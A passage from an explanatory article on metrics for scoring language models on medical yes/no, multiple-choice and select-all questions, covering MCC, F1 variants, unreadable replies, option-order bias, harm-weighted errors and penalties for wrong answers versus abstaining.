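Zhang and Beheshti distinguish judging the reasoning in a note from choosing among given answers to a medical question. Their results apply to yes/no judgements and do not show that models' scores on multiple-choice exams are inflated in the same way.

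### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Many test sets have no natural pairs. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which *DocTalk* used on PubMedQA, gives no credit for a constant answer and needs only the four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Its lowest value, −1, means that every answer is wrong. For the embolism test:

- Model A: (60 × 880 − 20 × 40) / √(80 × 100 × 900 × 920) = 0.64
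- Model B: (90 × 790 − 110 × 10) / √(200 × 100 × 900 × 800) = 0.58

The formula gives 0/0 for Model C and for a model that always answers yes. Evaluators can record this as zero, as Zhang and Beheshti did for runs where Gemma 3-4B flagged every note.

When a model does better than guessing, MCC is the geometric mean of two quantities. One is sensitivity + specificity − 1, which measures how well the model separates sick patients from healthy ones. It is 0.58 for Model A and 0.78 for Model B. The other is precision + negative predictive value − 1, which measures how far a doctor can rely on the answers. It is 0.71 for Model A and 0.44 for Model B. Model A has the higher MCC because so many of Model B's yes answers are wrong.

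*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) makes the standard case for MCC, which is that accuracy and F1 can be inflated, especially on imbalanced data, while MCC is high only if the model does well on all four cells of the confusion matrix. The results on the paired notes support this. In one configuration on MS-Test, Gemma 3-4B had a higher F1 than UltraMedical 70B (0.69 against 0.65) but a much lower MCC (0.09 against 0.28).

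*TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of metrics for clinical AI, explains that MCC, unlike F1, also stays the same if the evaluator swaps the positive and negative classes.

But because of the same symmetry, MCC cannot account for how much more a missed clot harms patients than a false alarm does. Model B has the lower MCC even if misses are harmful enough to make it the safer model.

MCC also depends on prevalence. If half the patients had a clot and each model kept its recall and specificity, Model A's MCC would be 0.62 and Model B's 0.78, which would reverse their ranking. MCC is therefore useful for detecting uninformative answers, but it is a poor way to choose between two models that both work.

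Some recent studies report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) beside accuracy. *CODA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on closed-ended questions about hospital records. On questions about hospital services, Grok 4.2 had an accuracy of 25.2%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many options there were and how often each was correct. Its MCC was 0.002, so its answers had almost no relation to the correct ones.

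### Which way models lean

Most of the models in the paired-notes study tended to answer "error", but a model's tendency could differ between languages. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes, where half contained errors, and 69% of the Japanese notes, where 64% did. UltraMedical 8B flagged about half of the English notes but only about 30% of those in other languages.

The wording of the prompt could matter even more. In the runs without randomness on MS-Test, MedGemma 27B flagged 75% of the notes as containing an error with the ordinary prompt and 14% with the conservative one. Its F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.30, while its balanced accuracy fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. Most of the drop in F1 therefore came from the model flagging fewer notes rather than getting worse at recognising errors.

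Several studies outside medicine have found that models lean towards answering "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models questions about legal texts, first with two neutral options such as "valid" and "void", then as yes/no questions. In English, the models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent neutral option. When Braun asked whether the models disagreed with a statement, so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five still gave more "no" answers. The lean was therefore towards the word itself. In German and Polish there was no clear pattern.

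Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, also trace models' bias toward "no" to the answer format. They tested four models on seven sets of questions, including PubMedQA, and found the bias strongest when the model lacked the knowledge to answer. Replacing "yes" and "no" with two written-out options reduced it, and allowing "I don't know" generally did too. Asking the model to reason step by step tended to make it worse. If the same holds for diagnosis, a model could miss more cases of unfamiliar diseases because it defaults to "no".

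Larger comparisons show that the direction differs between models. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from statements such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party." They subtracted each model's accuracy on questions whose answer was "no" from its accuracy on those whose answer was "yes":

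| Model | Difference | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.34 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.25 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.10 | Slightly yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | +0.73 | Strongly yes |

Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% on the lower of their two accuracies, which limits the both-correct rate. The test was somewhat harsh, because Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could and some questions used ambiguous negatives. Changing "Is it incorrect that…?" to "Is it not correct that…?" raised Sonnet 4.6's share of yes answers from 23.5% to 84.5%, but many people would also take the second question as an invitation to agree.

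Newer models still have this problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on moral dilemmas in 23 configurations, and every configuration had some bias tied to the form of the answer. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strongly biased towards the word "no", while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 had the strongest bias towards "yes". Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so these results concern consistency, not accuracy.

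Medical images add another influence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, gave seven models yes/no questions from three benchmarks and then replaced the images:

| Image | Share of yes answers | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 48.7% | 76.2% | 87.1% |
| None | 49.6% | 54.4% | 79.0% |
| A black rectangle | 30.4% | 54.0% | 79.4% |
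| An unrelated medical image | 29.4% | 56.0% | 90.1% |

The models answered "no" much more often when given a black or unrelated image. With no image, the average share of yes answers hardly changed, because increases in some cases offset decreases in others. For a given model and benchmark, the share changed by 13 percentage points on average. The models were also most confident when given the wrong image, so their confidence can't be used to tell whether an answer comes from the image or from habit.

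Evaluators can sometimes remove the bias. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found a moderate lean towards "no" in 12 open models on test sets with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. They measured the average log-probability that each model gave to "yes" and to "no" on 100 questions with known answers, then subtracted these averages from its log-probabilities on the other questions before reading off its answers. On one reading-comprehension set, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%, so the bias had caused most of the model's errors.

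The corrections rarely transferred to another model, prompt or dataset. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the original improvement in both bias and accuracy. By that standard, about 10% of transfers to another model or another prompt succeeded, as did 22% of those to another dataset. An evaluator therefore has to measure the bias again whenever the model, prompt or test set changes.

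## Multiple-choice questions with one correct option

Precision and recall do not carry over directly from yes/no tests to multiple-choice exams, because an option such as C means something different in every question. An evaluator could treat C as the positive class and compute recall, but the result would only be the share of questions with the correct answer C on which the model chose C, not the detection rate of any disease.

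Accuracy needs no positive class, but some papers still define it with the two-class formula. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) introduced RxBench, a test of prescription review that includes 1,150 questions with five options and one right answer. The paper defines accuracy on these questions as (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).

To use that formula, an evaluator would have to treat each option as a separate yes/no judgement. A right answer would then give one true positive and four true negatives. A wrong answer would give one false positive (the option chosen), one false negative (the correct option) and three true negatives. A model that got every question wrong would score 3/5, or 60%.

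The published scores of the 18 models range from 50.9% to 88.1%, and two are below 60%, so Yang and colleagues must have computed the plain share of right answers. The results are fine, and only the formula is misleading. Applying it literally would change the range to 80.4% to 95.2%, make the weakest model look respectable, and shrink every gap between models by 60%.

### Why micro-F1 equals accuracy

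Micro-F1 is a single F1 score computed from the total true positives, total false positives and total false negatives across all classes. For a multiple-choice exam, each answer letter is a class, and the evaluator gets these totals by treating each letter in turn as the positive class.

Suppose the model answers B and the key says D. The answer is a false positive for B and a false negative for D. Every error therefore adds exactly one of each, and every right answer adds one true positive. If the model gets 80 of 100 questions right, the totals are TP = 80, FP = 20 and FN = 20:

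- Micro-precision: 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80
- Micro-recall: 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80
- Micro-F1: 160 / (160 + 20 + 20) = 0.80

Micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy on these questions, regardless of the number of options or how the errors are distributed. Reporting micro-F1 alongside accuracy therefore adds no information.

The proof requires exactly one answer to every question. A blank is a false negative for the correct letter, but it isn't a false positive for any letter. If the model gets 80 questions right and 10 wrong and leaves 10 blank, then TP = 80, FP = 10 and FN = 20. Precision is 80/90 = 0.89, recall is still 0.80, and micro-F1 is 160/190 = 0.84. Accuracy over all 100 questions is 0.80. A gap between micro-F1 and accuracy is a sign that some answers are missing.

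### Unreadable answers

Some blanks are deliberate refusals, but many are replies from which the marking program could not extract a letter. Evaluators treat these replies in different ways. Here are three results for the same 100 replies, 10 of them unreadable:

| Treatment of the 10 unreadable replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 80/100 = 80% |
| Leave them out | 80/90 = 89% |
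| Read them again more tolerantly, and find 6 right answers | 86/100 = 86% |

Counting replies in the wrong format as incorrect makes accuracy depend on both medical knowledge and the ability to follow the format. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They gave several open models extra medical training and tested them on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Their strict scoring program accepted only a letter that followed the word "Answer". Their lenient program also accepted, for example, a lone letter on the last line or the last option named in the reply.

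| | Unreadable before training | Unreadable after training | Gain, strict marking | Gain, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 6.4% | 0.6% | +4.92 points | +1.66 points |
| EuroLLM-9B | 2.3% | 4.2% | −0.15 points | +1.70 points |

About two thirds of OLMo's apparent gain came from learning to write the answer where the marking program looked for it. EuroLLM became less likely to write the answer there, so strict marking hid a real improvement. With lenient marking, the two models gained about the same amount.

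Unreadable replies can lower a score much more than this. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked models to sort news articles into four topics. In one configuration, their first program could not read 76% of the replies from Llama 3.3 70B, and macro-F1 was 0.256. A better program read all but 2% of the same replies, and macro-F1 rose to 0.785.

Excluding unreadable replies is the most generous rule, and it is risky because failures are rarely random. If a model rambles mostly on hard questions, excluding those replies means it is scored on an easier set. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excluded the 1.3% of replies that its program could not read. A manual check found that nearly half of such failures contained several contradictory answers, so marking those replies wrong seems better than excluding them. With only 1.3% of replies affected,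 though, the choice could change accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

A second language model can match badly formatted replies to an option. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) used this method for questions about medical images. Some replies still had no usable answer, and a manual review traced part of the problem to the questions themselves, including options that didn't fit the question and images too poor to judge.

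Evaluators with access to token probabilities don't need to read a model's written replies. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) took the model's answer to be whichever letter from A to D had the highest probability of being the next token. On 4,183 MedMCQA questions, this raised the accuracy of MedGemma-4B, Google's small medical model, from 47.6% to 51.8%. They attribute the gain partly to right answers that the marking program had failed to extract. But only 1.4% of the written replies were unreadable, so failed extraction can explain at most a third of the gain.

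The right marking rule depends on how the answer will be used. Lenient marking is closer to what matters when a doctor will read the reply, but a missing letter should count as a failure when software needs the letter to act. Either way, a published score should be reported with the share of unreadable answers, especially in comparisons of a model before and after training.

### Macro-F1 and weighted F1 over many classes

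Some multiple-choice tests offer the same options every time, such as a fixed list of diagnoses or levels of urgency. Each option then has a constant meaning, and its precision and recall are informative again. Macro-F1 gives all the classes equal weight, while weighted F1 gives each class a weight in proportion to its number of cases. With K classes, of which class k has n_k cases out of N and an F1 of F1_k,

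weighted F1 = (n_1 × F1_1 + … + n_K × F1_K) / N

The same weighting applied to recall gives accuracy exactly, because n_k × recall_k is the number of right answers in class k.

In *SurgWound-Bench*, Xu, Tsilimigras and colleagues (2025) tested models on photographs of surgical wounds. One question asked whether the infection risk was low, medium or high, and another asked whether the patient needed home care, a clinic visit or emergency care. In their full collection, 87.5% of the wounds needed only home care and 2.6% needed emergency care.

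The published recall figures imply that the infection test had 114 low-risk, 18 medium-risk and 5 high-risk wounds, and that the urgency test had 119 home-care cases, 16 clinic visits and 2 emergencies. These counts are enough to calculate how a system that always chose the most common answer would score. Xu and colleagues trained WoundQwen for the task but did not further train HuatuoGPT-34B, a medical model.

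| | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Infection risk** | | | |
| Always "low" | 83.2% | 0.756 | 0.303 |
| WoundQwen | 83.2% | 0.845 | 0.626 |
| **Urgency** | | | |
| Always "home care" | 86.9% | 0.808 | 0.310 |
| WoundQwen | 82.4% | 0.822 | 0.403 |
| HuatuoGPT-34B | 74.5% | 0.763 | 0.477 |

On infection risk, WoundQwen got 114 of 137 answers right, the same number as a system that always answers "low". But WoundQwen correctly identified 12 of the 18 medium-risk wounds and 2 of the 5 high-risk ones, while the other system would miss all 23. WoundQwen therefore has a clearly higher macro-F1, even though the two have the same accuracy.

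On urgency, WoundQwen had lower accuracy than always giving the same answer, and it missed both emergencies. Missing them barely lowers weighted F1, because they carry 1.5% of the weight. HuatuoGPT-34B found both emergencies but raised four false alarms, so it had the highest macro-F1 despite the lowest accuracy.

HuatuoGPT-34B's higher macro-F1 doesn't make it the better triage tool. Its lead over WoundQwen depends on two photographs, because its F1 of 0.5 on emergencies contributes 0.167 to its macro-F1, more than twice the lead. It also recognised only 1 of the 16 patients who needed a clinic visit, while WoundQwen recognised 5. Recall for each class, with the number of cases, is more useful here than any of the averages.

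HuatuoGPT-34B's results also show how to spot missing answers. Its micro-F1 on urgency is 0.767, but its accuracy is 0.745. It answered 102 of 137 questions correctly, so a micro-F1 of 0.767 implies that only 129 answers counted. The other eight questions apparently had no usable answer.

In an ordinary exam, the options change with every question, so a low F1 on D shows that the model chooses D too rarely or at the wrong times, not that it handles a particular disease or drug badly. When Sadanandan and Behzadan put three worked examples in the prompt, MedGemma-4B answered A on 76% of the questions, although A was right on only 32.2%. It answered D on 5%, although D was right on 21.3%, so its F1 on D was at most 0.38. Its accuracy was 35.7%, hardly better than the 32.2% it would have scored by always answering A. Comparing how often the model and the answer key use each letter shows this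 preference more directly than macro-F1 over the letters does.

### Checking for a preferred position

A more direct test is to reorder the options and ask again. When Sadanandan and Behzadan moved every option along by one place, MedGemma-4B's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. That result needs replication because it is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper, in which accuracy on 1,000 of the questions averaged 45.1% over four different orders and varied little between them. One possible explanation for the drop is that the marking program did not move the answer key along with the options.

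Stronger models seem less sensitive to the order of the options. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options on the US law school admission test. Leading models changed 0.5% to 6.2% of their answers, and small models changed 25% to 30%. Accuracy stayed about the same even for the small models, because they lost about as many right answers as they gained. Their changes therefore look like unstable guessing rather than a preference for a particular letter.

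An evaluator also has to repeat the test without shuffling to separate the effect of order from random variation. Warner and colleagues did this on M-ARC, a small medical reasoning benchmark. The gap between Grok 4's best and worst scores was 11 points when the order changed and 2 points when it stayed fixed. For GPT-5.1, the gaps were 5 and 3 points, so order made little difference beyond random variation.

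The MedBench evaluation in *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models*, described in the first section, builds the check into the score by moving the right answer through all five positions. Its published definition of accuracy gives partial credit for each version the model answers correctly. A stricter rule would give credit for a question only if all five answers were right. Under that rule, a model that always answered A would score zero, and a model that guessed at random would pass about one question in 3,125. MedBench applied such an all-or-nothing rule to its questions with several correct options, presenting the options in ten different orders.

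MedBench also reports robustness, which measures whether a model gives the same answer however the options are ordered. The ten models together had 86% accuracy and 94% robustness on medical knowledge, compared with 80% accuracy and 79% robustness on safety and ethics. If both medical knowledge figures cover the same questions, the models gave the same wrong answer in every order at least 8% of the time, and a preference for one position can't explain those errors.

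*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) varies more than the order of the options, using seven versions of each question from three sets of medical exam questions. One version is the original. The other six always put the right answer at D, remove the letters, replace the letters with Roman numerals, replace the right answer with "None of the provided options", ask for the three wrong options, or offer no options. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model gets right in all seven versions, and ReCon is the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong.

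| | Average accuracy | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same accuracy, but their ReAcc scores differ by 8.5 points. Accuracy alone would have hidden that.

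Some of the fall from accuracy to ReAcc is unavoidable because ReAcc gives a model seven chances to fail instead of one. If GPT-5-mini's errors had been independent between versions, its ReAcc would have been about 0.844 to the seventh power, or 31%. Its actual ReAcc was 58%, so its errors were concentrated on certain questions. ReAcc also measures more than the effect of reordering the options. Accuracy fell most when "None of the provided options" was the right answer, which makes the question harder. The models tested are also well behind the best models of late 2026, and Cocchieri and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini with low reasoning effort.

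Three of the stronger models still typically scored 40–50% when they were given only the four options without the questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. A score of 50% on such an exam is therefore weaker evidence of medical knowledge than its margin over random guessing suggests.

### Harmless and dangerous wrong options

Accuracy scores every wrong option as zero, however bad it would be for the patient. One of Sadanandan and Behzadan's questions was about organophosphate poisoning, which certain pesticides cause. When prompted to reason step by step, MedGemma-4B correctly named atropine as the antidote but then chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. This error lowers accuracy by the same amount as a wrong answer about the longest cranial nerve.

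The wrong option a model chooses is informative even without a harm rating. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 189 language models on 14 benchmarks. A statistical method that used the specific option each model chose predicted the models' answers to other questions better than methods that used only whether each answer was right or wrong.

To measure danger, somebody has to rate the wrong options. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) had clinicians rate harmful advice on a scale based on a World Health Organization framework, with the classes none, mild, moderate, severe and death. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24 when it scores models' open-ended recommendations. An evaluator could apply the same weights to multiple-choice errors. Take two invented models on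 an exam of 100 questions:

| | Right | Mild errors | Moderate errors | Severe errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 18 + 16 + 0 = 34 |
| Model Y | 84 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 + 32 + 96 = 136 |

Model Y is more accurate than Model X but does four times as much harm. The weights of 1, 8 and 24 are open to dispute, since the NOHARM researchers chose them to give stable rankings and did not base them on measured harm to patients. But the ranking of X and Y hardly depends on them. If moderate and severe errors have the same weight, Model X does less harm whenever that weight is more than about 1.7 times the weight of a mild error.

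The main obstacle to rating wrong options is labour, since RxBench's 1,150 questions have 4,600 of them. Evaluators can avoid most of this work by rating only the wrong options that at least one model chose. Having two clinicians rate these independently would also show how reliable the ratings are.

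## Questions with several correct options, and answers withheld

When a question has several correct options, each option is its own yes/no question. Precision and recall then have a clear meaning again, and a reply can be partly right. Suppose a test asks "Which of these conditions are reasons not to prescribe this drug?" and gives five options, of which A, C and D are correct. Evaluators mark such questions in three main ways.

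- All-or-nothing accuracy, or exact match, gives a point only to a reply with every correct option and no wrong one.
- F1 per question counts the correct options picked as true positives, the wrong options picked as false positives, and the correct options left out as false negatives. The evaluator computes F1 for each question and then takes the average.
- F1 on pooled counts (micro-F1) adds up the three counts over all questions and computes F1 once.

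| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 |
| All five options | 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reply "A, C" omits a contraindication (a reason not to give the drug), so a doctor who relied on it might harm a patient. Ticking all five options adds two false contraindications, so some patients might go without a drug that would have helped them. These mistakes are very different, but their F1 scores are only 0.05 apart.

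Ticking every option also takes no knowledge. If k of n options are correct, it has an F1 of 2k / (k + n), the same as a constant "yes" with prevalence k/n. In this example, it scores higher than "A, B, C", which has two correct options out of three. Using F-beta with β = 2, because omissions are more dangerous, favors ticking everything even more, giving it 0.88 compared with 0.71 for "A, C".

All-or-nothing accuracy gives no credit for ticking every option or for the partly right answer "A, C". *SPM-Bench* (2026), a microscopy benchmark, describes the rule as too strict because it scores a partly right reply the same as a completely wrong one. Recall + specificity − 1, computed within the question, separates the two replies, giving 0.67 for "A, C" and zero for ticking everything.

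All-or-nothing scores also depend on the number of options. If a model has an independent 90% chance of judging each option correctly, it gets 59% of five-option questions entirely right but only 21% of fifteen-option questions.

F1 averaged over questions can differ from F1 pooled across them when some questions have more correct options than others. Suppose one question has two correct options and another has eight. A model picks two wrong options on the first question, and all eight correct options and no others on the second. Its average F1 is 0.50, but its pooled F1 is 16 / (16 + 2 + 2) = 0.80. If it instead got the first question right and picked eight wrong options on the second, its average F1 would still be 0.50, but its pooled F1 would be 0.20. Papers often call the per-question average "macro-F1", although that name usually means an average over answer classes.

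### Accuracy of 35% and F1 of 83%

In *LingLanMedBench*, Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on traditional Chinese medicine and reported all-or-nothing accuracy, along with precision, recall and F1 per question. In *Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?*, Zhu, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on children's medicine and reported accuracy and F1.

| Questions | Model | All-or-nothing accuracy | F1 |
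|---|---|---|---|
| Patent medicines | GPT-5 | 35.4% | 83.3% |
| Patent medicines, 400 hardest | GPT-5 | 6.5% | 64.6% |
| Patent medicines | Qwen3-235B | 44.8% | 85.4% |
| Patent medicines | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.2% | 86.3% |
| Paediatrics | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 87% |
| Paediatrics | GPT-5-mini | 43% | 86% |
| Paediatrics | GLM-4-9B | 17% | 77% |

GPT-5 chose exactly the right set of options on about one in 15 of the hardest patent-medicine questions, yet its F1 might look mediocre but usable. In paediatrics, the best model got more than twice as many questions entirely right as the weakest, but their F1 scores differed by only 10 points. If three of five options were correct on a typical question, selecting every option would give an F1 of 75%, almost as high as GLM-4-9B's. Reports of F1 for this kind of question should therefore include that baseline.

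Whether Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3.1 ranks higher also depends on the metric. DeepSeek-V3.1 found more of the correct options (recall of 91.5% against 87.7%) but also added more wrong ones (precision of 84.3% against 86.1%). It ranked higher on F1, while Qwen3-235B ranked higher on all-or-nothing accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues, like RxBench, define accuracy with the two-class formula that includes true negatives. If they had applied it to each option separately, GLM-4-9B's F1 of 77% would have meant an accuracy of at least 63%. Its reported accuracy is 17%, so they must have counted an answer as correct only when every option was right. They don't specify whether they calculated F1 from pooled counts or averaged separate F1 scores. Readers can sometimes work this out when a paper also gives precision and recall. Pooled F1 is exactly the harmonic mean of pooled precision and recall, while averaged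 F1 is usually lower than the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. For DeepSeek-R1 on patent medicines, the harmonic mean is 88.5% and the published F1 is 87.0%, as expected from averaging.

*Overview of the ClinIQLink 2025 Shared Task on Medical Question-Answering* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) gives formulas for both kinds of F1 on its 714 list questions, but its leaderboard has a single column headed "List F1". Llama 3.3 70B came first with 0.682, though the organisers had used that model to generate the questions. Qwen3-32B scored 0.373, despite getting 73.7% of the single-answer questions right. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.484, so the larger model's problem may have been the format of its lists rather than its medical knowledge.

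*MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses micro-F1 for tasks in which a model assigns several labels to a case. The stated reason is to balance performance across frequent and infrequent labels, but micro-F1 pools the counts for all labels, which gives frequent labels more weight. If a model finds 90 of 100 cases of hypertension and none of 5 cases of HIV, with no false alarms, its micro-F1 is 0.92, while the average of the two labels' F1 scores is 0.47.

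### Too many options or too few

A model can identify most of the correct options and still fail a question under all-or-nothing marking because it picks too many or too few. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 select-all-that-apply questions from six fields, including biomedicine. OpenAI's o3 had the best all-or-nothing score, 41.8%, with a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 81.2%. Llama 3.1 70B had higher precision, 89.6%, but it picked about one option too few on average. Its recall was 60.6% and its all-or-nothing score was 17.9%.

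In a further test with three models, Xu and colleagues stated the number of correct options in the prompt. The average all-or-nothing score rose from 33% to 54%, while precision barely changed. Many of the original zeros therefore occurred because the models selected the wrong number of options.

On the patent-medicine questions, 13 of the 14 models had higher recall than precision, which suggests that they tended to pick too many options. Hua and colleagues likewise attribute the gap between accuracy and F1 to models misjudging how many options to choose.

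Some exams use a fourth rule, which gives half credit for an incomplete reply. In *INS-ActBench* (2026), a test of insurance mathematics, this raised every model's score because leaving out correct options was the more common error. In the drug question, a reply that omits a contraindication would get half credit, while a reply that adds a needless contraindication would get none. If omissions do more harm, this rule favors the more harmful error.

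### Coverage and accuracy among attempted questions

Evaluators can also let a model reply "I don't know". *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when a classifier should withhold an answer, given the penalties for an error and for withholding.

Two figures describe a model that can withhold answers. Coverage is the share of questions it attempts, and accuracy among attempted questions is the share of those it gets right. If a model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 right, its coverage is 60% and its accuracy among attempted questions is 80%. Multiplying the two gives 48%, the share of all questions it answered correctly.

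When a model leaves blanks, its accuracy among attempted questions is the same as micro-precision, the share of its answers that are right. The 48% is the same as micro-recall, the share of all available right answers that the model gave. A model that attempted only ten questions and got them all right would have 100% accuracy among attempted questions but would have answered only 10% of the test.

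A model that gives a confidence score can trade coverage, the share of questions it attempts, for accuracy by withholding its least confident answers. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate on attempted questions against coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applied this method to PubMedQA and to a set of scientific claims. The models had nearly the same accuracy and macro-F1 when they had to answer every question, but withholding answers often halved the error rate.

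### EBMQA: 22,000 questions with an "I do not know" option

Avnat (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, tested two models from early 2024, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on part of EBMQA, a set of 105,222 questions. A program wrote the questions from a database of findings in more than 50,000 published studies. In the test, 22,000 numeric questions asked for the range containing a statistic, such as how often a disease causes a certain symptom. Another 2,542 "semantic" questions asked which findings were most common in a disease, and these could have several correct options. Every question included "I do not know" as an option.

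| Numeric questions | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 14,005 (63.7%) | 21,215 (96.4%) |
| Right | 8,583 | 12,038 |
| Wrong | 5,422 | 9,177 |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Right answers as a share of all 22,000 | 39.0% | 54.7% |

Avnat defined accuracy as the share of attempted questions answered correctly and concluded that Claude 3 outperformed GPT-4 on numeric questions. Over all 22,000 questions, attempted or not, GPT-4 scored higher. On the semantic questions, the models had nearly the same accuracy (68.7% and 68.4%), but GPT-4 attempted more of them. The totals of correct semantic answers include fractions, so Avnat must have given partial credit.

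Part of Claude's lead on numeric questions came from skipping harder ones. On the 13,867 questions that both models attempted, Claude got 61.2% right and GPT-4 got 59.5%. The published counts imply that GPT-4 got only 51.5% right on the questions it attempted and Claude skipped, so Claude's choice of questions to skip was better than random. Avnat found no significant correlation between answer rate and accuracy across medical fields, but that comparison can't show whether a model skips the harder questions within a field.

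Two doctors and four medical students answered 100 of the numeric questions. On the questions they attempted, they averaged 82.3%, against 64.3% for Claude and 55.8% for GPT-4. When they also had to guess where they had said "I do not know", their average fell to 78.2%. The company that owns the database funded the study and employs most of its authors. Both models are now far behind the best ones.

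### What a penalty for wrong answers changes

Accuracy over all questions gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that the best strategy under such scoring is never to abstain. If Claude had guessed blindly among three ranges on the 7,995 numeric questions it skipped, it would have added about 2,665 right answers and 5,330 wrong ones, and its score would have risen from 39.0% to about 51%.

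A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses w points, and "I don't know" earns zero, the expected score from answering is p − w(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of being right. Answering raises the expected score only when p is above w / (1 + w).

School exams often set the penalty for a wrong answer, w, at 1/(n − 1) for n options, so that a blind guess scores zero on average. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried this on general-knowledge tests with 31 models, telling them they could abstain. The ranking stayed close to the ranking by accuracy, and GPT-5 models rarely abstained. This is unsurprising, because with five options the penalty is 1/4, and answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%.

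Medicine may need a much larger penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target in the prompt and setting the penalty to match. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. In general, a target of t needs a penalty of t / (1 − t), the same ratio that net benefit uses to weigh false alarms. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

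On EBMQA's numeric questions, the size of the penalty decides which model ranks higher:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.0% | 54.7% |
| 0.5 | 26.7% | 33.9% |
| 1 | 14.4% | 13.0% |
| 2 | −10.3% | −28.7% |

GPT-4 gave 3,455 more right answers than Claude and 3,755 more wrong ones, so if a right answer earns one point, Claude ranks higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.92 points (3,455/3,755). With a penalty of 2, a system that always replied "I do not know" would beat both. These scores assume that the models would have given the same answers under every scoring rule, but a model told about the penalty might have abstained more.

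### Withheld answers and missed diagnoses

A penalty makes "I don't know" look safe, but a patient with a clot still needs a diagnosis. Suppose Model A may withhold an answer on the embolism test, and does so for 50 patients:

| | Embolism in the key | No embolism in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Model A answers yes | 60 | 10 |
| Model A answers no | 10 | 870 |
| Model A withholds an answer | 30 | 20 |

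Among the 950 patients with an answer, accuracy is 97.9%, up from 94%, and recall is 86% (60 of 70), up from 60%. But the model still identifies only 60 of the 100 clots. Of the 40 it missed before, it still misses 10 and now withholds an answer for the other 30.

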